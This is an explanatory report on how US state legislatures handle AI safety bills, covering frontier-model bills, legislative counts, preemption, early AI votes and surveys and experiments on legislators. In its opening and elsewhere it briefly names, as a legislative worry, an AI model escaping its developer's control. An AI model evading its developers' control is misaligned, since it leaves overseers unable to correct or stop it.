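# How US state legislators approach AI safety bills

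## What an AI safety bill is and how a state legislature handles one

An AI safety bill is a proposed law aimed at severe harm from highly capable AI systems. Legislators who sponsor such bills worry about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or one that escapes its developer's control. In the United States, the states have done most of this legislating. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was the first state or federal bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). The governor vetoed it, but California, New York and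 Illinois have since enacted narrower laws.

### From introduction to signature

A lead legislator, called the sponsor in most states and the author in California, introduces the bill. In California, "sponsor" instead means an outside organisation that backs the bill and often helps write it. The chamber's leaders send the bill to one or more committees. In many legislatures the committee chair decides whether it gets a hearing, and a bill without one usually dies in committee.

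At a bill hearing, the lead legislator presents the text, witnesses speak for and against it, members ask questions, and the committee often votes the same day. Committees also hold informational hearings, where they invite experts to explain a subject and do not vote. Testimony from the two should be interpreted differently, because a witness at a bill hearing has usually come to get a particular text passed, changed or stopped.

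Legislators can amend a bill at almost any stage, and those leading it often give up provisions to win votes. Connecticut's SB 2 of 2025 began as a broad set of rules for "high-risk" AI. The state senate passed a much reduced version, mostly about transparency, but even that never became law (Gluck, Do and Rice, *The State of State AI*, 2025).

A bill that clears its committees goes to a floor vote of the whole chamber, then repeats the process in the other chamber. (Nebraska has only one chamber.) Both chambers have to agree on the same text before it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto, but in most states they need a supermajority.

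Governors also negotiate changes to bills. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its frontier AI bill, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to negotiate changes. She signed it on condition that legislators amend it to match California's law almost exactly, according to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). So a roll call may record support for a text that differs a good deal from the eventual law.

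Many bills fail because the legislature runs out of time. Most states work in two-year sessions, and MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker run by a government-relations firm, lists 44 states that entered the second year of a session in 2026. In 23 of them, an unfinished bill from 2025 could carry over. In the other 21, it expired and had to be introduced again. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year. On average, fewer than 15% of state bills on any subject become law.

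### Part-time members and borrowed expertise

Few state legislatures resemble Congress. Legislative professionalism is the extent to which a legislature has full-time members, staff and long sessions. Political scientists often measure it with the Squire Index, which uses Congress as its benchmark. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) ranks 43 legislatures this way. California, Pennsylvania, New York and Massachusetts were the most professional, and South Dakota, Utah, North Dakota and New Hampshire were the least.

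In the less professional legislatures, the pay is too low to live on and the session is short, so most members have another job. Many also have no policy staff of their own, so those who want to regulate frontier models have to get the bill's text and the arguments for it from someone else.

Legislators can get text for a bill from a backing organisation or from a model bill, a template that a group publishes for legislators in any state to copy. The American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative legislators and businesses, publishes a model "right to compute" act, which would limit government restrictions on using computing power. Montana enacted a law based on that idea in 2025. Legislators also copy each other. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that the Massachusetts bill S. 2630 reproduces California's frontier law. The AI company Anthropic wrote a transparency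 framework and explicitly offered it to legislators, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Anthropic is one of the companies such bills would regulate. The people who know most about frontier models tend to have a stake in the bill, and a member without staff has few ways to check what they say.

States with more legislative capacity do not always produce more AI bills. In the 2023 and 2024 sessions, North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho, all in the lower part or near the middle of Langehennig's ranking of legislative professionalism, each produced a single AI bill. But Virginia ranked 33rd for professionalism and fifth for AI bills, and Texas ranked 24th and seventh. Party control also makes the effect of capacity harder to isolate, since Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures and Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. Langehennig calls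 the raw number of bills a "somewhat blunt" measure, which seems right because it counts careful and careless bills equally.

### What sets safety bills apart

Most AI bills have nothing to do with catastrophe. A bill may place duties on the company that builds an AI system or on the company that uses one in its business. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) calls the first a developer and the second a deployer.

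Bills on automated decisions cover software that screens job applicants, tenants or insurance claims. They mainly aim to prevent discrimination, and they put many of their duties on deployers. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known example. Chatbot bills typically require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, and some require a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. Deepfake bills mostly punish the person who makes or spreads a fake image, whatever tool they used. Bills on government use apply to public agencies. Texas, for example, now requires an inventory of the state's AI systems.

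An AI safety bill places duties on developers before anything has gone wrong, and it defines the risks it covers by how much harm they could cause. State frontier bills usually define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 or 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage.

The categories can overlap. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list 2026 bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that combine duties on catastrophic risk with a requirement to publish a plan for protecting children. A legislator could vote for one of these bills without having any view on catastrophic risk.

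### The usual parts of a safety bill

Every safety bill has to define whom it covers. The most common test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the most common threshold is 10^26 operations. Many bills add a financial test. California's SB 53 of 2025 applies its strictest requirements only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million a year. Michigan's HB 4668 doesn't use compute and instead covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in total and $5 million on a single model. These thresholds exclude start-ups and universities.

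Critics of SB 1047 objected that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold starts to cover routine models, and it misses small models that reach dangerous capabilities through efficient training. A revenue test helps with the first problem but not the second.

The bill's central requirement is a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework normally covers tests for dangerous capabilities, what the developer will do if it finds any, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Developers have to publish the framework, though they can usually redact trade secrets. The leading companies were already publishing such documents voluntarily, under names like "responsible scaling policy", but their practices varied.

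A transparency bill lets a company choose its own safety practices and only requires it to tell the public what they are. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness is that a company can write an undemanding framework and then comply with it.

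Incident reports cover events after a model's release, and sometimes before it. The developer must tell a state official when, for example, someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights or a model causes mass casualties. As of July 2025, the California bill set a deadline of 15 days and the New York bill set one of 72 hours, according to a comparison by Phillips-Robins and Singer.

Bills protect whistleblowers because employees may see a danger long before any official could. The California and Michigan bills in the same comparison barred retaliation and required companies to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

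Penalties are usually civil fines. In the California, New York and Illinois laws, only the state attorney general can enforce the duties, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The laws include no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue under them. SB 1047 would have gone further by creating new liability for developers whose models caused critical harm.

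Some bills set stricter requirements, such as yearly outside audits, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, or a duty to build in a way to shut a model down fully. CSIS compared six state bills up to June 2026 and concluded that the strictest approaches had failed and that the ones close to existing industry practice had become law. That conclusion mostly holds, but Illinois's law does require audits.

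### How small the category is

MultiState counts "only a handful" of safety bills each session among the thousands of AI bills it follows. The percentage is harder to calculate because there is no agreed definition of an AI bill.

The retail trade group RILA (2025), citing MultiState, reports that 118 of more than 1,080 state AI bills became law in 2025. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) does give a total of 1,080 bills, with just under 11% signed, but that count dates from the summer, when some legislatures were still in session and some bills were awaiting governors' decisions. The full-year count was 145 laws out of 1,208 bills.

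Other trackers use different criteria for which bills to include. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) reports figures from a Vanderbilt University database and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's count. The Future of Privacy Forum, the non-profit where Gluck and colleagues work, included only bills likely to affect private companies.

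| Count for 2025 | Bills | Enacted | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, summer | 1,080 | 118 | Anything related to AI, down to study groups, budget items and self-driving cars |
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 145 | The same |
| Vanderbilt, to 11 August (Winters and Weiland) | 1,065 | 219 | All AI legislation active in the year |
| New York University, full year (Brennen) | not given | 159 | AI laws, with data centre laws counted separately |
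| Future of Privacy Forum, to October (Gluck and colleagues) | 210, in 42 states | 20 | Bills that could affect private-sector AI |
| IAPP, to July (Winters and Weiland) | 56 | 6 | Private-sector rules that apply across industries |

The counts differ mostly because some trackers include a broader range of bills. Vanderbilt and MultiState counted almost the same number of bills that summer, but Vanderbilt counted nearly twice as many laws, probably because it included more statutes that only touch on AI. Trackers also define "enacted" differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's 20 includes nine bills that had passed both chambers but were still awaiting a governor's decision. New York and some other states also introduce identical companion bills in both chambers. MultiState counts New York's pairs twice among bills introduced but once among laws, which slightly understates the success rate.

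In the Future of Privacy Forum's chart of bills by category, "AI safety" accounts for 5.4% and "frontier/foundation" models for 2.9%. These percentages shouldn't be converted into numbers of bills, because the chart must use some base larger than 210. The smallest category, finance, is 0.4%, which would be less than one bill out of 210. The chart supports only a rough estimate of a few per cent, and the list it covers already leaves out most AI bills.

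Few of the AI laws that states pass place duties on AI companies. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found such duties on developers or deployers in 33 of them, or 12%, across 12 states. The 276 include 43 laws that set budgets or appropriate money, which lowers the percentage. MultiState found 26 laws with private-sector duties among the 136 it had counted by November 2025. Those 26 come from 13 states, one more than Hayden found over three years, so the two must have used different criteria. Most of the laws that impose such duties concern matters like health care and chatbots.

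People have reasons for choosing one of these numbers over another. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence of "fifty states going in fifty different directions". Hayden quotes him and wrote the memo partly to answer him.

### Preemption

That dispute is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme law of the land", so a state law gives way where Congress has validly overridden it. Congress can do this narrowly, for instance by setting a national minimum that states may exceed, or broadly, by barring states from regulating the subject at all. A moratorium, in this debate, is a federal ban on state AI laws for a set number of years; the Senate voted one down 99 to 1 in summer 2025. The usual argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different definitions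 and deadlines, which Jones (2026) sets out for a technology trade association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. Hayden replies that existing laws are few and largely address the same concerns, though he accepts that a well-drafted federal standard could be useful. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and President Trump's December 2025 order relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding broadband money. State legislators have prepared for Congress to act. The California, New York and Illinois laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards.

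## 2019 to 2023: what legislators believed and how they voted on early AI bills

The AI laws that states passed from 2019 to 2022 dealt with matters like job interviews, insurance prices, bail and facial recognition, and none was an AI safety law. But they are the earliest evidence of how each party reacts to proposals to regulate AI. Legislators voted on them before the parties had settled positions on the subject and before ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the technology familiar. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), is the most detailed account of the period. It surveys state legislators and then follows a handful of bills through committee and onto the floor.

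### The survey of state legislators

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators to follow up an earlier email experiment on the same people. Only 129 offices in 44 states took part, and staff could answer for a legislator. Nobody replied from California, where legislators would later write the first safety bill, or from Texas, Delaware, Indiana, Nevada or New Jersey. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators, a gap that the article's phrase "slightly more Republicans" seems to understate. The respondents were otherwise much like legislators in general, for example in sex, years in office and the professionalism of their legislatures.

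The parties mostly agreed on general questions. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Given a choice of two statements, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said the risks would not be too hard to address. A privacy law had 64% support. Requiring companies to do risk assessments for certain AI products, the closest item on the list to a modern safety bill, had 45% support, and the parties did not differ significantly on it. Respondents ticked the laws they wanted, so the other 55% may have been indifferent rather than opposed. Careful management of AI had 96% support, but few politicians would probably oppose it.

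The parties disagreed about how far government should go. The survey offered three options: hard governance (formal regulation of AI), soft governance (monitoring and incentives without formal regulation), and self-regulation by companies. The parties also disagreed about some uses of AI but not others.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
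| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefers hard governance | 67% | 38% |
| Prefers soft governance | 33% | 53% |
| More risk than benefit in police use | 51% | 18% |
| More risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| More risk than benefit in automating labour | 30% | 18% |
| More risk than benefit in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| More risk than benefit in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

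Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own AI expertise.

The question's wording probably accounts for part of the gap on policing. It included the claim, attributed to civil rights groups and some researchers, that predictive policing increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods without reducing crime. Legislators already had party positions on that argument, regardless of their views on the software.

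Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats put more weight on international bodies and, less clearly, on academics. But when asked specifically about ethical and social issues, both parties ranked academics second on average. That suggests legislators from both parties might listen to an academic witness, at least on some subjects.

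For a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a figure near 50% is about 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*). That is about 9 points either way for all 129 respondents, 15 for the roughly 43 Democrats and 11 for the roughly 84 Republicans. The margin on the gap between the parties is about 18 points. The gaps on hard governance, police use and autonomous weapons are all well above that, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The 12-point gap on automating labour could easily be noise. Because the sample is small, the survey could also have missed a real party gap of 10 or 15 points, which weakens the findings of agreement. Some respondents skipped questions, so the true margins are a little wider.

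The response rate is a bigger problem, because the formula holds only if every legislator was equally likely to answer. Fewer than 2% answered, and they may have been the ones who already cared about AI. If legislators who wanted to regulate right away were twice as likely to reply as the others, say 2.4% against 1.2%, a survey result of 65% would mean that only 48% of all legislators held that view. The bias could also run the other way, and the survey doesn't show its direction. Matching the sample to the population on age or sex wouldn't correct for differences in interest in AI, which nobody measured among the people who didn't reply.

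The sample has too many Republicans, but this matters less because reweighting it to match the actual party balance would raise overall support for hard governance only from about 48% to 51%.

The survey also barely covered catastrophic risk. It introduced AI with examples such as spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis, and only the question on autonomous weapons came close to addressing mass harm. A legislator who called social and ethical risks a major concern in early 2022 was more likely thinking of privacy or bias than of a model escaping its developer's control.

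### Four cases in three states

For the case studies, Jacobson and colleagues started with 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most promoted AI or set up a body to study it, but six imposed new rules. They dropped one of the six, Alabama's law on facial recognition, because they couldn't get enough legislative records and already had a similar law from Colorado. They treated two Illinois laws as one case, which left four cases.

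In 2019, Greg Chaney, a Republican state representative in Idaho, sponsored HB 118, a bill on pretrial risk assessment tools. These programs estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges can use the score when they set bail. The bill at first required the tools to be "free of bias". Some committee members denied that the tools were biased. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers also opposed the bill, arguing that cash bail was the real injustice and that the bill would block a reform. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft the bill. Its members lose business when courts release people based on a risk score instead of bail.

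The bill narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then moved an amendment, the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), that deleted the original text and required the tools to be transparent. Under the new version, the public could inspect the data and documents behind a tool, and defendants could see how it had calculated their own scores. In an interview for MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, Chaney said he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones, and hoped that outsiders would use the disclosures to expose any bias.

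People supported Idaho's HB 118 for different reasons. The ACLU of Idaho wanted to limit racial bias (*HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm*, 2019). The conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation scored the bill favourably because it opened up government records (Haunschild, *House Bill 118*, 2019). An ACLU witness reminded the committee of a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions, which interested some members who had been sceptical. The amended bill passed the House 66 to 2 and the Senate 33 to 0, and the House approved the final text 60 to 0 (LegiScan, *ID H0118*, 2019).

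**Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** HB 2557 required employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI worked and get consent, according to the synopsis in LegiScan's *Roll Call*. It passed with support from both parties, and two people representing the Chamber of Commerce registered in favour. A Republican member called it a good "personal protection bill". Mary Flowers, a Democrat, worried that a notice would do nothing about discrimination and would give employers cover to use the software.

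Two years later, HB 53 added a reporting duty. Employers that relied solely on AI to decide who got an in-person interview had to send demographic data on applicants to a state department for analysis, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 53* (2021). Keith Wheeler, a Republican, defended the bill as "dipping our toe in the water", but some members thought even reporting was too much to ask of small businesses. Jacobson and colleagues describe the vote as an emerging partisan divide, but the bill passed the House 112 to 5 and the Senate 43 to 11, according to LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021). The House vote is weak evidence of a divide, and the Senate vote is only somewhat better evidence.

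In 2021, Colorado's SB 169 prohibited insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other traits. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for big changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics appeared. In the Senate committee, all four Democrats voted for the bill and all three Republicans voted against it, Nieberg (2021) reported for the Associated Press. The bill later passed the House 41 to 23 and the Senate 21 to 14, and Jacobson and colleagues classify it as a party-line vote.

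They also describe the law as self-testing and self-reporting "without enforcement", which understates it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), insurers must maintain a risk management framework, and their chief risk officers must attest that they follow it. The insurance commissioner can investigate how insurers use data and can use what they submit in legal action. Republicans may therefore have voted against the bill as much because it imposed enforceable rules as because of the arguments about race.

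**Colorado facial recognition, 2022.** A year later, SB 113 limited how state and local agencies could use facial recognition and set up a task force to study it. Agencies had to file a notice and say what the technology was for before they bought or used it, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022). Jacobson and colleagues write that the law paused purchases by police and schools, but the bill's title in LegiScan's *CO SB113* (2022) mentions a temporary ban on new contracts only for public schools. All six academics who gave evidence supported the bill. The opposing witnesses came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

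The bill passed the House 53 to 12 and the Senate 28 to 7. According to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022), every Democratic senator voted for it and the Republican senators split seven to seven, though its party labels may reflect later party switches. Some Republicans who had spoken strongly against the insurance bill voted for this one.

Jacobson and colleagues attribute part of the result to divisions among the technology's users. A police chiefs' association wanted a pause on buying it, while David Shipley, of a body that shares information between law enforcement agencies, described its public safety benefits. But the hearing record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB22-113* (2022) lists Shipley as testifying for the bill. The users may have been less divided than the article suggests, and the vendors may just have had few allies.

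### Partisan triggers and subsystem shopping

From the survey and these cases, Jacobson and colleagues argue that AI has no natural party. Whether a bill splits legislators depends on four "partisan triggers":

- **How supporters define the problem.** A new problem, such as a program whose workings nobody can inspect, can attract both parties. A familiar dispute, such as racial discrimination, brings familiar party positions with it.
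- **Which policy tool the bill uses.** Notice and disclosure are easier for Republicans to accept than formal regulation.
- **Who takes part.** Academics can help a bill win votes from both parties, while a contest between business and civil rights groups tends to divide them. An industry that AI threatens, like bail insurance, can bring Republicans round to regulation.
- **Which policy subsystem the bill falls into.** A subsystem is the set of committees, agencies and interest groups that regularly handle a subject such as insurance or criminal justice. A bill assigned to an area where the parties already fight is likely to inherit the fight.

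"Subsystem shopping" means deliberately choosing a friendlier policy area for an issue. Political scientists already used "venue shopping" to mean taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the desired answer, such as a court instead of a legislature. In subsystem shopping, the advocate changes what the issue is understood to be about, and the institution can stay the same. Chaney did something like this in Idaho when he talked about society's growing tolerance of intrusive technology instead of the merits of bail reform. In Colorado, the researchers think that combining schools with policing kept the facial recognition bill from becoming an ordinary fight about crime.

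The theory is plausible, but four cases are too few to test it well, and all four became law. Most bills die, and a study of enacted bills will miss any trigger strong enough to kill a bill in committee. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the same mechanisms should operate less visibly in failed bills, which may be true but is an assumption.

The two Colorado bills are also hard to compare. They came only a year apart, but they differed in the problem they addressed, the policy tool, the witnesses, the policy area, and whether they regulated private companies or the government. Any of these differences could explain why more Republicans voted for the second bill.

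A simpler explanation, that Republicans opposed bills imposing substantial costs on established businesses, fits the votes about as well. The Idaho and Colorado facial recognition laws mainly restricted public agencies. The first Illinois law required little more of employers than a notice and a consent form. The insurance law put continuing duties on a large, organised industry, and the vote on it split along party lines. This explanation overlaps with Jacobson and colleagues' account of tools and participants, but it doesn't need the framing of the problem or the idea of subsystems.

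Idaho offers the best evidence that framing mattered, because the argument for the same bill changed within one chamber and session. But the amendment also replaced a demanding test with a disclosure rule, so the burden changed along with the argument. Chaney said opponents feared that a strict bias rule would stop the tools from being used at all. Republicans dominated the legislature, so much of the dispute was within one party. The case shows how a sponsor can rescue a bill, but it is weaker evidence about what divides Republicans from Democrats.

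"Shopping" also implies intent, and Chaney's speeches are some evidence of that intent. For Colorado, the article shows that the bill covered both schools and police but not that anyone combined them to win Republican votes.

The article's most useful idea may be what the researchers call "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties can vote for a disclosure law but want opposite things from it. Democrats may see the law as a first step towards stricter rules, while Republicans may see it as an easy way to prevent them. Flowers's worry about the Illinois notice was an early version of this idea. If the idea is right, a lopsided vote for a transparency bill is weak evidence of how the same members would vote on audits or liability.

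### Roll calls on AI bills

A study of many more votes also found that the type of bill mattered. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, began with 181 state AI bills introduced between 2018 and 2022, 27 of which became law. They found 32 roll calls, mostly on final passage, with more than 1,700 individual votes.

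Two people independently read each bill and sorted it into one of two groups, then met to settle the unclear cases. A bill counted as consumer protection if it had language about protecting the public from misuse of AI, preventing discrimination or promoting equal opportunity. Colorado's facial recognition bill went into this group. Every other bill counted as "non-consumer protection", which Parinandi and colleagues treat as essentially economic development. Their example is Utah's SB 96 of 2020, which set up a technology partnership between universities and companies. They then estimated how a legislator's party and ideology affected the chance of a yes vote, controlling for factors such as the state's income and unemployment.

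Nearly all Democrats and most Republicans who voted on consumer-protection bills voted yes. Being a Republican lowered the predicted chance of a yes vote from 99.8% to 84%, and conservative ideology lowered it further. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect.

That last figure has two limitations. Legislative leaders seldom schedule a final vote they expect to lose, so the bills Republicans disliked most may never have reached the floor. The 1,700 votes also come from only 32 roll calls, and members of a chamber tend to vote together, so the votes provide much less information than 1,700 independent ones would. The party difference on consumer protection remained after the analysis was adjusted for this grouping.

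The two categories are also rough. "Non-consumer protection" contains every remaining bill, so it can group a study commission with a subsidy. Consumer protection includes both notice requirements and bans. The article describes Idaho's law as a prohibition on algorithmic bias, but Chaney's amendment removed that prohibition. The contrast between the categories is still informative, but like the four cases, it can't separate a bill's subject from how much the bill demands of companies.

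Parinandi and colleagues also measured how differently the parties voted on each roll call. Early AI votes were not very partisan, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on all subjects. With so few roll calls, a couple of contentious bills could produce much of that rise, as could a shift towards bills on discrimination, even if no legislator changed their mind. The printed formula for the measure halves the difference between the sizes of the two parties' margins, ignoring their direction, so a vote with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against would score zero. This is probably a misprint, because removing the inner absolute-value signs gives the usual measure, the gap between the parties' yes shares.

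Weak evidence suggests that full Democratic control made a state more likely to pass an AI law, but there was no sign that it made states introduce more AI bills. Legislative professionalism had no significant effect on either, which fits Langehennig's finding that better-equipped legislatures don't reliably produce more AI bills.

In an August 2025 interview (Grossmann 2025, *Making AI policy*), Parinandi called the study "already dated" because its data stopped in 2022. He said both parties were now competing for AI investment and Democrats had become more hesitant to regulate. Asked about extinction and mass unemployment, he said legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem". That was a fair description of most state bills, but the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed two months earlier, was an exception.

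Later data give some support to the idea that the least contentious bills pass most easily. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) looked at 386 bills from 2025. By October, 38.6% of the bills on responsible governance had passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. The researchers suspect governance bills met little ideological resistance, but they didn't analyse how individual members voted.

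### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The survey of state legislators and the roll calls both stop in 2022, so neither can show whether ChatGPT changed legislators' views. The closest before-and-after comparison is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which is based on surveys of 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The respondents served in counties, cities, towns and townships. None answered as a state legislator, and Hatz and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to state policymakers.

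The share of legislators who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Each wave included nearly 300 Republicans, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain their 25-point rise. The raw percentages suggest that Republicans moved more than Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' regression, which used the full five-point scale of agreement and corrected for the large number of comparisons. The two waves surveyed different people, so some of the change could come from who chose to answer. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the rise, though the survey can't rule out other events of that year.

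Across 2022 and 2023, 72% of officials favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Support for specific policies, including this one, did not change significantly between the two years. Republicans remained less supportive than Democrats of most policies, even though the parties had similar expectations of what AI would do. Republican officials in 2023 were much more willing than those in 2022 to say that government should regulate AI, but not measurably more willing to back any given rule. Just over half of officials said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

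## The 2021 experiment: do legislators respond to expert information?

Most state legislators have to learn about AI from outsiders, who first have to get their attention. In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff tested ways of getting it by emailing nearly every state legislative office in the country. They reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) that offices responded more to expert information than to an email about the sender, but responded just as much to a story as to expert information.

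### What the emails contained

Schiff and Schiff preregistered the study, recording their plans before they collected the data. They worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices. The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December, and the researchers randomly varied the rest of the content.

Some offices received a story. One example, which Schiff and Schiff describe in a later blog post, was about Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information, meaning neutral facts about AI and a link to a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

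The emails also varied in framing. Some presented AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, for instance between the United States and China, and others emphasised its social and ethical effects. Three kinds of content and two framings made six versions. Each office received one at random, so differences in response should come from the email rather than the kind of office.

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff don't treat this difference as a real advantage for stories. The ethical and economic framings did equally well among legislators of both parties.

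Schiff and Schiff were surprised that the stories succeeded, because they had expected technical expertise to matter more on a subject as complex as AI. But the control email contained almost nothing about AI. Offices may have preferred an email about a subject to one about an organisation, in which case any reasonable content on AI might have done as well as the fact sheets. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that expertise had no special advantage over stories than that expertise itself attracted legislators.

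### How many offices that might be

The 28% and 34% are relative gains, and the paper's abstract doesn't give the underlying rates. A similar trial gives some idea of their scale. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which researchers emailed state legislators about child maltreatment in spring 2021. The first email reached 6,509 legislators. About 18.7% viewed it, 3.2% clicked through to the policy brief and 0.3% asked for a consultation with the researcher.

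If 3% of Schiff and Schiff's control group engaged, the rate would be about 3.8% with expert information and 4.0% with a story. With three groups of equal size, about 2,400 offices each, about 20 more offices would have engaged with expert information than in the control group, and a story would have added only four or five more than that. If the control group's rate was 10%, the gains would be about 67 offices with expert information and 82 with a story. The control group's true rate could be outside this range, since Schiff and Schiff counted webinar registration and attendance as well as clicks.

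Relative figures can also mislead because researchers calculate them differently. Purtle and colleagues report that the view rate was 42.6% higher for one version of their email than for another. The rates were 22.8% and 14.9%, an increase of about 53% by the usual method. They seem to have divided the difference by the midpoint of the two rates.

The email version with the most views mentioned economic impact in its subject line and gave the cost of child maltreatment in the legislator's own state. It drew more views from Democrats but not from Republicans. It didn't lead to more clicks on the email's link, which stayed close to 3% for all three versions. The effect on views is also uncertain. Purtle and colleagues assigned the versions by state, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for similarities among legislators in the same state.

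### Which legislatures responded

Offices in more professional legislatures engaged more with Schiff and Schiff's emails, whether the emails contained a story or expert information. This might be because those offices have staff to read them. Schiff and Schiff didn't assign professionalism at random, so other differences between states could also explain the result.

The researchers see a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most. An email costs almost nothing to send, but it seems to work best on offices that already have research staff. An organisation that wants to reach the others might have to call or visit.

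Engagement was also higher in states with less experience of AI legislation. Schiff and Schiff link this to the dilemma, but a state can lack AI laws and still have legislative staff. The subject may have been newer to those legislators, in which case the same emails might get a weaker response now that legislators in most states have dealt with AI bills.

### What a click can show about a vote

A click shows that someone in the office was interested enough to look, but that person may have been an aide. Purtle and colleagues note that in their own trial they could track offices but couldn't tell legislators from staff. A legislator might also click because they disagree with the email or want to know what the other side is arguing.

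The information could affect a vote only if it reached the member, changed what the member believed and then mattered more than party, constituents and donors, and only if there were a bill to vote on. Schiff and Schiff measured none of this, and their title refers only to agenda-setting, which is how a subject comes to policymakers' attention.

Attention can still matter because a single legislator can introduce a bill, even though passing it takes a majority. Attention from twenty extra offices across 50 states would hardly affect floor votes, but it could make a real difference if one of those offices belonged to a legislator looking for a subject to take up.

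Jacobson and colleagues got answers to their follow-up survey from only 129 offices, too few to show whether the emails had changed anyone's opinion. Even if those offices had split evenly among the three kinds of email, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would have been about 21 percentage points. All the emails came from one think tank, so the experiment couldn't test whether the sender matters too. It might, because Republicans in the survey ranked private companies higher as sources on AI than Democrats did.

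Neither framing was about catastrophic risk, so emails on that subject might have drawn a weaker or a stronger response.

No newer experiment on state legislators and AI policy seems to have been published. Research on policymakers and AI is scarce in general. When Hatz and colleagues reviewed earlier work on US policymakers' views on AI, they knew of only one study, a survey of local officials about uses such as autonomous vehicles and surgery. The evidence on whether experts can change a politician's position comes from studies of other topics.

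### Whether expert findings change positions

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), Lee surveyed 690 state and local policymakers about needle exchanges, a ban on genetically modified foods, and rent control. Lee chose these subjects because the expert findings appeal to different parties. Democrats are more likely to welcome the finding on needle exchanges, and Republicans the one on rent control.

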